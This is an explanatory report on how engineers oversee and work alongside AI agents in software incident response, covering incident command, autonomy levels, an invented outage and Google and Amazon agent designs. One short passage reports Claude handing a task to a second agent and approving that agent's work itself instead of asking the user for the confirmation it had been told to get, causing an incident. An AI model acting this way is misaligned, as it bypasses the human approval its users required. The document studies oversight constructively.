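# Human roles in high-stakes engineering under AI assistance: oversight, incident response and psychological safety

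## Outages, the people who respond to them, and AI agents

In software operations, incident response means noticing that a running system has failed, limiting the harm and getting the system back to normal. People used to do nearly all of this, with help from scripts and dashboards. AI agents, which are language models that plan steps and act through tools, now do much of the investigation and some of the repair. As a safeguard, engineers approve what an agent proposes, watch it work or take over when it gets stuck, and they are responsible for the result. Pilots, nuclear operators and doctors have worked alongside automation for decades, so some of the best evidence on how people cope in this role comes from outside software.

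Engineers call the live system that users depend on "production", to distinguish it from the copies on which they test changes. An incident is an unplanned failure or degradation of production that needs a response. It can happen without any single component failing. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) introduces such outages with a day in 2019 when people searching Google Maps for places in Japan mostly could not find them.

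Somebody has to be reachable when an outage happens, so teams keep an on-call rota. Monitoring software sends an urgent alert, or page, to the phone of whoever is on duty, and many teams have a second engineer as backup. Google's *Being On-Call* gives typical response times of 5 minutes for services that users touch directly and 30 minutes for less urgent ones. The 5-minute limit is so short because a service that promises to be up 99.99% of the time can be down for only about 13 minutes a quarter. An engineer who takes 15 minutes to reach a laptop has already exceeded that. An engineer on a 30-minute rota can go to the cinema with a laptop in a bag, but one on a 5-minute rota can go about as far as the laundry room, according to Great Circle Associates' *How often should your engineers be on call* (2018).

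Much of what a responder does in the first minutes of an outage follows a runbook, the written steps for diagnosing and fixing a known kind of failure. One common step is a rollback, which restores the previous version of the software. Before taking any such step, a careful engineer considers its blast radius, meaning how much of the system and how many users it can harm. Restarting one server out of a thousand has a small blast radius, while sending a faulty setting to all thousand at once has a very large one.

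### The stages of an incident

Handbooks divide an incident into detection, triage, diagnosis, mitigation, repair and postmortem. Google's *Incident Response* recounts, almost minute by minute, an outage that illustrates these stages and shows how poorly real events follow their order. The outage hit a service that creates and runs clusters, which are groups of machines on which customers run their own software.

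Automatic tests detected the problem at 6:41 one Thursday morning, Pacific time. They were failing to create new clusters, and the failures paged Zara, the on-call engineer in London. Triage means working out how bad a problem is and how large a response it deserves. Zara confirmed that customers could not create clusters either, saw that existing clusters were fine, and declared an incident at 7:06. As a rule of thumb, Google's *Managing Incidents* recommends declaring an incident if the problem needs a second team, if customers can see it, or if an hour of concentrated analysis has not solved it.

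Diagnosis, a cycle of guessing at a cause and testing the guess, took most of the morning. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* recommends recent changes to the system as a good place to start, but that day's release was not the cause. An error message pointed to security certificates, yet the network and the certificate process each seemed to work when the engineers checked them separately. At 9:56 the team had a plausible cause, a corrupted file that the clusters appeared to be fetching from an outside supplier, DockerHub. Engineers began an hour-long rebuild so that the clusters would fetch the file from somewhere else, but at 90% they found a second place that used the bad path and had to start again. Meanwhile another engineer, looking for a shortcut, discovered that the clusters were already fetching the file from Google's own copy of DockerHub's library, which meant the corrupted file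 was inside Google. The engineers responsible for that storage deleted it at 11:59, two hours after the team had first suspected the file, and by 12:11 the errors had stopped.

Responders should usually mitigate an outage, which means stopping the harm, before they have finished diagnosing it. Google's troubleshooting guide tells engineers to ignore the urge to hunt for the cause first and compares them to novice pilots, who learn that their first job in an emergency is to fly the aeroplane. A responder might send traffic to a healthy site, turn off a struggling feature or roll back a release. If a bug is permanently corrupting data, Google suggests that freezing the whole system may be better than letting it run. The cluster team had no such crude measure ready, which is one reason customers waited so long.

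Repair removes the cause of a failure, whereas mitigation only stops the harm. In 2017, a bug made Google Home speakers fetch voice-recognition files 50 times more often than expected. The team stopped the harm three times, in part by raising a limit on traffic. But it let the faulty release keep rolling out before anyone understood the bug, and over one weekend users lost half their requests. Nobody formally declared an incident.

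The last step is the postmortem, a written analysis of what happened. The postmortem for the cluster outage contained 28 follow-up tasks. Google requires a full timeline after any significant incident and asks writers to focus on events rather than the people involved.

### Who does what in a response

A responder is anyone working on the incident. When there are several responders, an incident commander coordinates them and makes or assigns the decisions. In Google's scheme, an operations lead directs the hands-on technical work, and a communications lead keeps customers and management informed. The commander holds every role that nobody else has taken, so in a small incident one person may do everything.

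PagerDuty's *Incident Commander*, a training guide from a company that sells alerting software, says that the commander makes no technical changes and does not need deep technical knowledge. Subject-matter experts supply that knowledge, and PagerDuty's *Different Roles* allows for several of them under a single commander.

The cluster outage shows why the split matters. Zara became commander by default because she had noticed the problem, and for two hours the first responders investigated separately, with little coordination. By 9:10 a dozen people were in the chat channel. She then handed command to a more experienced colleague in Seattle, who appointed leads and assigned an owner to each possible fix. By the end, 41 people had appeared in the channel.

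Under this scheme, only the operations team may change the system during an incident. Google illustrates the reason with an invented outage in which a colleague, without telling anyone, deploys a small change that he feels certain will help. The surviving servers restart and then fail. An AI agent with permission to change production could do the same thing, and faster, unless someone responding to the incident knows what it is doing.

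The command structure came from firefighting. Between September 22 and October 4, 1970, 17 major wildfires burned half a million acres of southern California, destroyed nearly 700 structures and killed 16 people. The fire services cooperated willingly, but Chase (1980), in *FIRESCOPE*, a US Forest Service report, writes that they were hampered by the lack of a central source of up-to-date information, too many radio frequencies, and different terms and organisation charts in each agency. A joint research programme began in 1972 and produced the Incident Command System, a shared vocabulary and set of roles that agencies could expand or shrink to fit the emergency. The agencies formally agreed on terms and procedures in 1976, according to FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System*. Google dates the system to 1968, which the fire services' own records contradict.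 The programme later became the model for the US National Incident Management System, according to Cal OES's *The History of FIRESCOPE in California*.

Software companies borrowed incident command from firefighters. In *Incident Command for IT*, Chapman describes creating Google's version after working as a search-and-rescue pilot and incident commander. Firefighters in 1970 had struggled more with coordination than with skill or courage, and large outages often go wrong for the same reason.

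### How far an AI agent acts by itself

Unlike an ordinary script, which runs the same steps every time, an AI agent chooses each step based on the result of the last one. For example, it might query some logs, notice an odd pattern, look up recent changes and then propose a restart. How much the agent may do on its own matters most for the people around it, and there are three broad levels of this autonomy.

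At the lowest degree of autonomy, the agent investigates and makes suggestions, and a person decides and acts. *AI in SRE*, a Google white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues on site reliability engineering (the company's name for the work of keeping services running), describes a tool of this kind. The tool intercepts an alert and spends about two minutes collecting related evidence before an engineer sees it. It has read-only access to production.

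At the middle degree, the agent prepares a specific action and carries it out once a person approves, which engineers call having a human in the loop. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) walks through a simulated case. A page arrives, the agent recommends restarting a failing task, and the on-call engineer reads the plan, thinks it looks solid and types an approval. The restart fails, so the agent looks for a deeper cause and finds one in a recent configuration change. The engineer's approval didn't ensure that the plan was correct, but a failed restart does little harm.

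At the highest degree of autonomy, the agent acts alone, with a human either on or out of the loop. With a human on the loop, the agent acts without asking while a person watches and can stop it. Google's white paper describes an agent that applies fixes to minor incidents, waits a set time and checks whether the alert has cleared. Engineers have a "Red Button" that pauses every agent action in progress. With people out of the loop, nobody can intervene, and people find out what the agent did afterwards or not at all. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a framework for deciding how much autonomy to allow in software security, Ghanem (2026) suggests this arrangement for merging and ranking duplicate alerts, since that changes nothing in the system itself. Ghanem still asks for audits, presumably because nobody would read an alert that the software wrongly ranked last.

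The boundary between on the loop and out of the loop is less clear than the definitions suggest, because a stop button helps only if somebody is paying attention when the agent acts. If the engineer learns of an action from a notification ten minutes later, the action has in practice gone ahead without a human on the loop, even though the organisation chart may show one.

A single agent can also have different degrees of autonomy at different times. In the Google design, the agent needs a person's approval for critical operations but not for minor ones. If production looks abnormal, a separate safety check can withdraw the agent's permission to act alone and send the request to an engineer. Asking whether an agent has a human in the loop is therefore usually too coarse unless the question specifies the action and the conditions.

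### What makes an action high-stakes

Whether a mistake can be undone matters, as well as how much harm it could do. Suppose one mistake takes a shop's website down for ten minutes and another permanently deletes the order history of a few hundred customers. The outage affects far more people, but an engineer should be more afraid of the deletion because nobody can reverse it.

Ghanem treats reversibility as the most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost". Some mistakes are acceptable if the agent can undo them quickly. Ghanem also considers speed, comparing the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If a failure will spread across the system in two minutes and a proper review takes ten, nobody can properly review the decision in time. The organisation can either let the agent act within limits that a person set in advance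 or leave the agent out. Having an engineer click "approve" within the two minutes would add very little checking. Ghanem's other criteria are whether an independent check on the action exists and whether an attacker could manipulate the information behind it.

Reversibility is hard to judge because it changes with circumstances. Sending traffic away from one site is routine on a quiet night but dangerous when regional traffic peaks. A rollback is generally safe, but Carlesso and Medrano Llamas warn that it may not be while the service is receiving new configuration. AI is also making rollbacks riskier in general. When AI tools help developers release dozens of changes in quick succession, returning to yesterday's version can also remove a security fix released in between, which Papapanagiotou and colleagues call the Intervening Pull Request Problem. Responders who still assume that rollback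 is the safe default may therefore be wrong.

### Whether the safeguard can work

In Google's podcast interview *Matt Zelesko and the Future of SRE*, Zelesko, who leads Google's reliability teams, encourages wide use of AI for investigation, which changes nothing in production, but wants a human in the loop for mitigation "at this point". The agent described in the white paper has slightly more autonomy, since it already handles minor incidents alone. Both sources describe a job that is shifting from doing the work to supervising it.

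The interviewer, Matt Siegler, asked what happens when the machine hands control back to someone who no longer has the experience to use it. InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response*, an account of a recent practitioners' discussion, explains the same concern in more detail. If agents handle the routine failures, people are left with the unusual ones. They have had less practice and join after the agent has done the early investigation, but they are still responsible for the outcome. Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in 1983.

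Google's own advice on this conflicts. Its on-call guide warns that engineers who spend too long away from production lose touch with it, and recommends that each of them be on call at least once or twice a quarter. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call it "counterproductive" to preserve manual skills artificially when the work no longer scales, and would have engineers design the limits within which agents act. That may well be a better use of engineers' time, but under the same design, an agent that cannot find the cause of an incident passes it to a human, who then needs to know how to fix it.

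By Ghanem's standard, an operator in the loop who lacks the competence, information or time to judge an action "is not oversight", and an organisation should not count that person as a safeguard. Naming an approver is therefore not enough to provide oversight. Companies keep people in these roles to protect against the agent's mistakes, but the arrangement may not leave them able to do so.

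## What people do during an outage

This section follows an invented outage from start to finish to show what people contribute. Most of its details have counterparts in real incidents that researchers have studied. An online shop in London sells mainly to customers in the United States. At 2 a.m., which is 9 p.m. in New York, its checkout stops working, 20 minutes after a configuration change elsewhere in the system. The shop's AI agent investigates alerts but has no permission to change production.

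### 2:03 a.m.: the first explanation

A page wakes Ruth, the on-call engineer. Nine out of ten customers who try to pay get an error. Ruth looks for a recent change to the checkout software and finds none. The error log repeats the message "payment timed out", and the AI agent reports that the most likely cause is a failure at the outside company that processes the shop's card payments. That company had an outage three weeks ago, and Ruth remembers it well. By 2:08 she is confident enough to start switching payments to a backup provider.

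In the master's thesis *Trade-Offs Under Pressure*, Allspaw (2015) found that engineers at the online marketplace Etsy searched for the cause of a real outage on December 4, 2014, in much the same order. They first looked for a link with the latest change to the software. When they found none, they widened the search to anything that might be contributing, then narrowed it to whatever came to mind most easily because the symptoms resembled either a recent incident or one that had been hard to diagnose. When making fixes, they trusted a colleague's review of a change more than automated tests.

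The Etsy outage involved eight engineers and disrupted the site's personalised homepage for about an hour during the Christmas shopping season. According to a summary of *Trade-offs under pressure* (2020), Allspaw combined interviews that prompted the engineers' memories with chat transcripts, alerts, code-change times and logs of which graphs they had opened. The result is unusually detailed, but one outage at one company cannot show how common these rules of thumb are or how often they mislead.

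Ruth never compared the payment explanation with another one. Experienced fire commanders rarely compare options either. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 commanders, who averaged 23 years' experience, about 32 difficult incidents. They identified 156 points at which the commander could have done something else. At 127 of those points, the commander had recognised a familiar type of situation and responded in the usual way. Commanders compared two or more options at fewer than 12% of the points. By their own estimates, they made about four in five of the decisions in under a minute.

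The researchers called this recognition-primed decision making. A commander notices a few telling cues, such as the colour of the smoke, and recognises a kind of fire. The commander then expects certain things to happen next and thinks of the usual response. If there is time, the commander checks whether that response will work here and adjusts it if necessary. The commander considers another response only if the first still looks unworkable.

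The interviewers looked for deliberation first and accepted other accounts only when they found none, so they probably did not lead the commanders to this result. However, the commanders were recalling decisions that had taken seconds, in some cases years earlier, and the researchers did not set out to judge whether the decisions were right. Recognition also depends on relevant experience. One fire, at an oil pumping station, burned for a week and was unlike anything the local commanders knew. More than half of their 22 decisions there involved comparing or inventing options, compared with about one in eight at the other incidents. Ruth has plenty of experience, but tonight she has recalled the wrong case.

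### 2:16 a.m.: doubting the data

The graph of failed payments drops almost to zero, and the agent reports that checkout is recovering. Ruth is suspicious, because she has not finished switching providers and nothing she has done so far could have helped. She opens the shop on her phone and tries to buy a pair of socks. The payment fails. The graph counts failures from records in the orders database, and checkout can no longer write any.

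Engineers have to doubt their instruments because they never see running software directly. They look at screens and infer the rest from a mental model, which is always incomplete and goes out of date as the software changes. SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA* makes this point in its report on a workshop in New York in March 2017. About 20 people attended, and teams from Etsy, IBM and the stock exchange IEX reviewed past incidents with researchers from Ohio State University. In one incident, several hundred servers began automatically installing a version of the Apache web server that would not start. The engineers also lost some of their monitoring tools, because those tools depended on Apache. All three incidents at the workshop involved a similar circular dependency. The companies chose the incidents and had contained all of them, so the workshop offers more evidence about how good responses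 work than about how often responses go wrong.

When the situation became confusing, the engineers in those incidents fell back on basic typed commands, which they found easier to understand than their automated tools. Ruth's attempt to buy socks is a similar check.

Her suspicion began when something didn't fit. Klein and colleagues describe a fire officer who led a crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what seemed to be the seat of the fire at the back. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was growing very hot and strangely quiet. The officer ordered everyone out without knowing what was wrong. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense, but the researchers inferred that the combination of heat, quiet and the water's weak effect did not match an ordinary house fire. Only three of the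 156 decision points depended on a mismatch like this, but missing one could have killed the crew.

### 2:24 a.m.: fixation

The payment company replies at 2:20 that its systems are normal. Ruth does not believe it, since companies can be slow to admit an outage, and at 2:24 she finishes switching to the backup provider. Payments through the backup fail with the same message. She spends the next five minutes looking for a mistake in how she made the switch.

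Ruth is now fixated, meaning she is holding on to an explanation that the evidence no longer supports. Fixation is much easier to identify afterwards. In another STELLA incident, a system for building and testing software kept stalling. The team suspected a message service run by an outside supplier, who assured them that the problem lay elsewhere. The team moved to a new copy of the service anyway, and that worked. Until 2:24 Ruth has done roughly what that team did. Her mistake is to explain away the result of a good test. The test is good because a fault at the first payment company should not affect the second.

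Stress makes fixation more likely. People under pressure tend to notice fewer cues and concentrate on those that seem central, which helps only if they have chosen the right ones. Ruth has already found the best clue of the night, that checkout cannot write to the orders database. She was thinking about payments at the time, so she dismissed it as a broken graph. Klein and colleagues cite two experiments by Howell in which time pressure made people worse at applying their own decision rules. The engineers at the STELLA workshop agreed that uncertainty and mounting damage can also push responders to take serious risks. SNAFUcatchers suspect that some decisions that later look foolish were attempts to fix the system before the company took a more drastic step, such as moving everything to a backup site.

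Ruth is tired, too. People woken from deep sleep are often slow and muddled for the first half-hour, and alertness is also low in the early hours of the morning. Tired people tend to underestimate how impaired they are, so somebody else may need to notice. Several people at the workshop thought that responders could judge one another's fatigue better face to face, but a team working from four different bedrooms can't do that.

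### 2:30 a.m.: calling in the right person

Ruth asks for help, and Helen takes over as incident commander. Helen asks what they would expect to see if the payment company were working properly. Ruth realises they would see two providers failing in the same way, which is what they have. A junior engineer might have found it harder to ask Ruth that question.

Helen then phones Tomasz, who moved to another team last year and is not on call. Tomasz wrote most of the code that handles errors in checkout. The company's directory no longer links him to that code, but Helen remembers because they used to work together.

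No one person could have handled the whole Etsy outage. David Woods, an Ohio State researcher who studies how people manage complex machinery, argues that as a system becomes more complex, any one person's model of it rapidly becomes less accurate. Responders therefore need to know about each other as well as about the software, and SNAFUcatchers observed that the experts in their cases did. About half an hour into the outage, the team had begun to suspect a part of the homepage that displayed blog posts. They brought in someone from the group that ran the blog, and together they decided to take down the post causing the trouble.

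When responders call an expert during an outage, somebody has to stop work to explain the situation. By then, the easy fixes have failed and the responders' attempts have changed the system. The expert needs to know what was happening before the failure, how it first appeared, what people have investigated and what their fixes did. An expert who has lost touch with the system may need so much explanation that the call is not worth making, so some experts keep up with the daily work even when nothing is wrong.

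The right person may also be busy with another incident. Great Circle's *Area Command* (2026) reports that at Slack, which had a few thousand engineers, it was not unusual to have half a dozen incidents at once on a weekday. When incidents needed the same person, their commanders could usually agree on which needed that person most, for example by putting the more severe incident first.

### 2:35 a.m.: telling customers

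While Tomasz logs on, Helen posts a notice on the shop's website telling customers that many of them cannot complete an order, that engineers are working on it, and that anyone who has paid without getting a confirmation should not try again. She added the last part because customer support has heard from people whose cards were charged although no order exists. She does not mention the payment company, and blaming it would have been a mistake. The complaints are also evidence that the payment company is at least partly working, since it is charging cards.

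Helen gives no estimate of when checkout will be back. Ruth and Tomasz are best able to make one, but doing so would take time away from working on the fault. SNAFUcatchers describe this as a real conflict, because the rest of the company also needs to plan and can do little without news. The organisations at the workshop handled it by appointing the equivalent of a communications lead. In one incident, managers saw that the engineers were busy and stayed away from their desks. Strictly regulated companies have less freedom, because rules may require staff to declare what kind of failure they have before they understand it.

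### 2:38 a.m.: recalling what nobody wrote down

Tomasz reads the error message and says it is misleading. Checkout reports "payment timed out" whenever any step takes too long, including a wait for the database. He chose the wording years ago, when payments were the only slow step, and never documented it. An AI agent could have learned what the message means by reading the checkout code, but nobody had asked it to. Other history, such as why a team stopped restarting a certain server on Fridays, is not in the code.

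Helen calls Idris, a database engineer, who finds that the orders database has reached its limit of 500 connections, which other programs use to send it requests. At 1:40, a configuration change had let the recommendations service, which suggests products to shoppers, hold 300 connections instead of 100. This caused no problems until 2:00, when a nightly job that plans the next day's parcels opened its usual 200.

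| Connections needed | Checkout | Recommendations | Warehouse job | Total (limit 500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary night, after 2:00 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| This night, 1:40 to 2:00 | 100 | 300 | 0 | 400 |
| This night, after 2:00 | 100 | 300 | 200 | 600 |

Ruth had sensibly begun with recent changes, but she looked only at changes to checkout.

The configuration change and the warehouse job were each harmless without the other. Richard Cook, a doctor who studied accidents, made the general argument in a short 1998 essay, *How Complex Systems Fail*. He argued that complex systems always contain many flaws, that no single flaw is enough to cause a disaster, and that failures happen when several combine. On this view, it is a mistake to look for one root cause. The essay has no data of its own, but SNAFUcatchers found the same pattern in all three of their incidents, where minor or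 nearly normal events set off weaknesses that had been there for weeks or months. It is hard to write a runbook for such combinations because nobody knows about them until they happen.

### 2:42 a.m.: keeping a shared picture

Four people are now working on the outage, and each knows a different part of what has happened. Ruth has been replying to customer support and has missed the last few messages. She is about to switch payments back to the original company, while Idris is about to free some connections to see whether checkout recovers. If they both go ahead and checkout recovers, nobody will be sure why. Helen posts a short summary of what they know, what they have ruled out and who is doing what, and asks Ruth to wait.

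Helen is maintaining common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people share and rely on when they work together. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, divide it into what people knew beforehand, what has happened since they started, and the current state of the work. Ruth has the first but has fallen behind on the other two. Klein and colleagues treat common ground as something people have to keep repairing by updating colleagues who were looking elsewhere, watching for signs of misunderstanding, and correcting misunderstandings before they do damage.

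"Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity" defines an activity as joint when people intend to work together and what each does depends on the others. Taking part involves a "Basic Compact", a mostly unspoken agreement to coordinate, to correct misunderstandings and to warn the others before dropping out. In one example, Bob drives behind Alice on the way home from a party because he does not know the route. If Alice has not clearly agreed to lead, Bob may take her detours as a sign that she is lost and stop following her. If Bob takes a wrong turn, Alice may assume that he now knows the way and stop leading him. Bob can fail to get home in either case, even if both of them drive well.

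This account is based on studies of conversations, relay races, traffic and American football coaching, and the researchers did not test it on outages. SNAFUcatchers' incidents support much of it, because responders had to spend effort on coordination beyond the technical work. But the workshop's organisers saw little explicit coordination among the experts, who wrote terse messages and could anticipate each other's actions. A commander who posts constant summaries could get in the way of a small team like that. Helen's summary is more useful because Tomasz and Idris joined late and neither has worked with Ruth before.

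### 2:47 a.m.: choosing what to sacrifice

Idris sets out three ways to free enough connections. Stopping the warehouse job would work at once, but the job would have to start again from the beginning, and the next day's parcels would leave half a day late. Restoring the old setting is the proper repair, but it means restarting the recommendations service on 20 servers, which would take a quarter of an hour. Switching recommendations off would take less than a minute, but it would leave the homepage half empty during a sale. Helen chooses the third option, and checkout starts working again at 2:51.

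A choice like this is a trade-off. *Hard Choices, Tight Timelines* (Maguire and Nash, 2024) follows Woods and colleagues in defining a trade-off as a choice between conflicting goals or between the risks of different errors. The Etsy engineers faced a milder version. Thirteen minutes after the first reports, they were discussing whether to turn off the homepage's sidebar, and nearly everything they did was meant to limit the harm before they restored the whole site. They decided by agreement among peers, and twice they released a change without waiting for the automated tests to finish.

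SNAFUcatchers point out that a successful sacrifice is the easiest kind to criticise, because the disaster it prevented never happened. The next morning, the marketing team can calculate what the empty homepage cost, but nobody will thank Helen for keeping the parcels on schedule.

Unlike Ruth at 2:08, Helen compared her options. Taynor, Klein and Thordsen (1990), in *Distributed Decision Making in Wildland Firefighting*, found a similar difference among 17 commanders running the response to a large forest fire. Across 110 decision points, the commanders mostly relied on recognition, especially for decisions about fighting the fire itself. For organisation and negotiation, which made up 28% of the critical incidents, they mostly weighed several options at once. A tool that recommends a single action may therefore suit Ruth's work better than Helen's.

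Helen had these options only because somebody had once built a switch for turning recommendations off and three colleagues were reachable at that hour. Woods calls this adaptive capacity, the ability of a system and its people to adjust when events go beyond what anyone planned for. In the conference talk *Why this stuff is hard*, Hochstein (2023) summarises Woods's view that this capacity is hard to keep because resources are finite and change never stops. Organisations also tend to use any spare capacity, which Woods calls the law of stretched systems. In the shop's configuration change, for example, an engineer gave recommendations 200 of the database's 500 connections because 300 sat idle during the day.

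Sometimes the spare capacity is accidental. In the Apache incident, the site stayed up because automatic updates were broken on a few servers, which therefore never received the version that would not start. If somebody had fixed the updates a week earlier, the site might have gone down.

### 3:10 a.m.: deciding when to stop

Checkout has been working for about 20 minutes. Idris wants to restore the old setting now, so that recommendations can return while Americans are still shopping. Helen says no, because the repair involves restarting 20 servers, everyone is tired, and a slip could take checkout down again. She leaves recommendations off and payments with the backup provider. She then posts a final notice for customers, asks one person to watch the graphs for another half-hour, and sends the others to bed.

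The Etsy team stopped at a similar point. They restored the sidebar but left its blog section off overnight so they could fix the underlying code the next day. Stopping early means the shop loses an evening of recommendations, but every further repair is a risky change. The engineers at the STELLA workshop judged that risk to be much greater when they did not know the cause. Helen does know the cause, so the main reason to wait is the state of her team.

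### How often people have to step in

The warehouse job that contributed to the checkout outage started automatically, and people resolved the outage. In *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, Nash (2024) used the VOID, a public collection of more than 10,000 incident reports, to study how common this is. A search for terms such as "automated", "load balancer" and "retry storm" produced 459 reports, which Nash reduced to 189 after a first round of coding. Nash recorded whether automation had detected the problem, contributed to it, hindered the repair or helped with it, whether people had intervened by hand, and whether the follow-up tasks involved automation. People had to intervene to resolve 75% of the incidents that involved automation.

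Nash concludes that automation plays several roles in incidents, can unexpectedly make them worse, and still needs people to resolve them. The 75% comes from incidents that involved automation and were serious enough to publish. People had to finish resolving most of these, but that doesn't mean automation fails three times in four. When software restarts a crashed server and nobody notices, there is usually no incident and no report, so the collection leaves out most of automation's successes. Companies also choose which incidents to publish. Nash presented the figure in October 2024, so it reflects ordinary automation far more than AI agents.

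### Whether software can coordinate the response

AI agents can now do part of Ruth's job, but Lorin Hochstein argues in *Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management* (Surfing Complexity, February 2026) that they do not attempt Helen's. The post lists nine products from companies including PagerDuty, Datadog and Microsoft. As far as Hochstein could tell, all of them focused on diagnosing and fixing the fault, and none tried to coordinate the people involved.

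Hochstein expects any single investigator, human or AI, to sometimes fixate on a wrong explanation. A company has to recover from every incident, so sooner or later it will need several investigators with different perspectives, and one of them may help just by asking a question like Helen's at 2:30. They need common ground, which somebody has to maintain. An AI agent can summarise the incident for anyone who asks, but the summary soon goes out of date, and at 2:42 Ruth did not know she needed to ask. An AI incident manager would have to notice, without being prompted, that a responder needed an update, which would require some idea of what each responder currently believed.

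This argument does not require a human coordinator, and Hochstein would welcome an AI that could do the job. But adding more agents will not necessarily prevent fixation. Five copies of the same model may all identify the payment company as the most plausible cause unless somebody assigns them different theories to investigate.

Newer designs divide the work among several programs. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a reasoning system at Google, AI Operator, that works out what to do and a separate system, Actus, that carries it out. Google also captures its engineers' operational memory for the tests that an agent has to pass, which might preserve some of what people like Tomasz know. Coordinating programs is much easier than noticing that a tired colleague has missed four messages. A company called Vibranium Labs replied under the Surfing Complexity post that it was building exactly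 what Hochstein found missing, an orchestrator that coordinates AI agents and handles the human side of incidents, but it gave no results.

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) is still useful for judging such products. It lists what a machine would need to do to work as a member of a team, including recognising when a teammate is in trouble, behaving predictably, accepting redirection, making its intentions obvious and directing people's attention without flooding them with messages. Klein and colleagues judged that no automation of the time, or on the horizon, could fully take part in a Basic Compact.

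Language models have since met some of these requirements, at least partly. An engineer can question current agents and redirect them in plain English. In the conference talk *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, Reed argues that responders cannot ask automation what it is paying attention to or turn it towards something more urgent. That is true of a program that adds servers when traffic rises, but too strong for current agents.

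Predictability remains harder to achieve, and using several agents can reduce it. Reed recounts a case, gathered from other engineers, in which a user told Anthropic's Claude to ask for confirmation before changing a phrase in some software. Claude passed the task to a second agent and then approved that agent's work itself instead of asking the user, which led to an incident.

An agent that follows the incident channel could probably do much of Helen's routine work now, including posting summaries and noticing that Ruth and Idris are about to confuse each other with their changes. It would have had more trouble knowing to phone Tomasz, because the company's records no longer connected him with checkout.

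## What AI agents do in incident response, and how well

Companies mostly use AI agents to find the cause of an incident. An incident agent consists mainly of a language model and a harness, the program that runs the model's queries and returns the results. The model may write dozens of queries before it reports a cause, and some agents then apply a fix.

### From an alarm to a brief

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes one investigation in detail. Somarouthu's team at Amazon runs the servers behind Kiro, an AI coding product, and built its incident agent with Kiro, so this is a company's account of its own product. Press reports have separately linked Kiro to an outage.

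At 2:33 a.m. on a Sunday, an alarm went off because answers from one of the AI models that Kiro offers were stopping partway through. Monitoring software opened a ticket, and a program that watches the ticket queue started an agent session to handle it. The session began with standing rules, tools and an index of 107 playbooks, each for one kind of situation. The agent opens a playbook only when a ticket matches it, because loading all of them at once would fill the model's limited working memory with irrelevant instructions.

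The agent measured the failure, classified it and checked possible explanations against the data. After 13 minutes and 35 seconds, it posted a brief on the ticket. According to the brief, customers were affected and the cause was either a bug in production or a problem with scaling capacity. The agent linked each claim to the query behind it and recommended a next step. The on-call engineer replied in one sentence, telling the agent either to escalate the problem or to deal with the bug. Somarouthu regards that judgement about which explanation to act on as the engineer's real contribution.

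Of all the agent's tool calls, 96.9% only read data. Diagnosis is fairly safe to hand over to an agent, since a useless query rarely does any harm. But the percentage does not measure risk, because one bad change among the other 3.1% could do more damage than thousands of queries.

Agents are well suited to thorough comparisons that few people would attempt in the middle of the night. A week earlier, an alarm on another model had looked like a general shortage of capacity. The agent matched every error to a record of which servers had handled the request, and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two isolated groups of servers. The other groups had none. This pointed to uneven quotas and exposed a bug in another team's system.

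For ambiguous cases, the team asks models from three different companies and treats disagreement as a sign that it needs more evidence. This should make the models less likely to fixate on the same wrong explanation, although the same broken graph could still mislead all three.

The team also stores each correction engineers give the agent and feeds it into every later session. After an unfamiliar incident, the agent drafts a new playbook for engineers to review. The review matters because mistakes can spread the same way lessons do. At one point, the software that captures lessons accepted whatever text was pending.

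An agent can also go wrong because it lacks information. *Shift-AI*, an account by Aires from the software company Mercedes-Benz.io, describes an agent that investigated one service when the fault was in another service it had recently begun to depend on. Nobody had added the new dependency to the agent's information, so the agent wrote a plausible report about the wrong service. An agent at the London shop without access to the database's connection counts could have written an equally convincing brief about payments. Aires's team now has its agents give a confidence level for each hypothesis and check for missing context. A person decides when to move from analysis to action.

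### From a diagnosis to a fix

Google's AI Operator also chooses fixes. Actus, the system that carries them out, checks each one first, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe how.

Suppose AI Operator sends a request to move traffic away from a failing site. Actus turns the request into a specific plan and does a dry run, which predicts the effects without changing anything. It confirms that the action relates to an open incident and that no conflicting change is under way. Fixed rules also limit how many such changes can happen at once and check that the remaining sites have enough capacity. These rules apply to requests from both agents and people.

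Such checks are much better at stopping dangerous actions than useless ones. If AI Operator has misdiagnosed the failure, moving the traffic may be safe without helping customers.

Google therefore also tests the diagnoses, by running its agents every night on a changing set of recent real incidents. A second language model grades each agent's reasoning and choice of tools, while a stricter automatic check compares the proposed fix with the correct one. An agent that proposes a rollback gets no credit unless it also names the right program and version. A new agent at first needs approval for every action. Google lets it act alone only in specific situations where it has succeeded consistently over time on incidents that human experts have checked.

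The tests need known correct answers, and Google collects many of these from its on-call engineers. When an engineer declares an incident under control, software suggests which action fixed it, and the engineer accepts, edits or rejects the suggestion. This saves a lot of work, but a tired engineer could accept a plausible suggestion that is wrong, which would add an error to the answer key.

Google reports that showing engineers an AI-generated hypothesis reduced the average time to mitigate an incident by 10% in a randomised comparison. It also reports a reduction of about 44% from dashboards that gather the relevant evidence for each incident, but that figure covers only the incidents the dashboards support, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not describe a similar experiment for it. Both results come from giving people better information. AI Operator, Google's most autonomous tool,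 has run in thousands of incidents, but the white paper gives no success rate for it.

### Seventeen weeks with one team

In *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, D'Antonio and Xie (2025) followed one team for longer. Both work at Amazon Web Services and were evaluating an agent built for their own team's service, which provides data reports online. Eight engineers took weekly turns on call. Over 17 weeks, they and the agent handled 232 tickets, 203 from automatic alarms and 29 from customers. The agent used Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic has since superseded.

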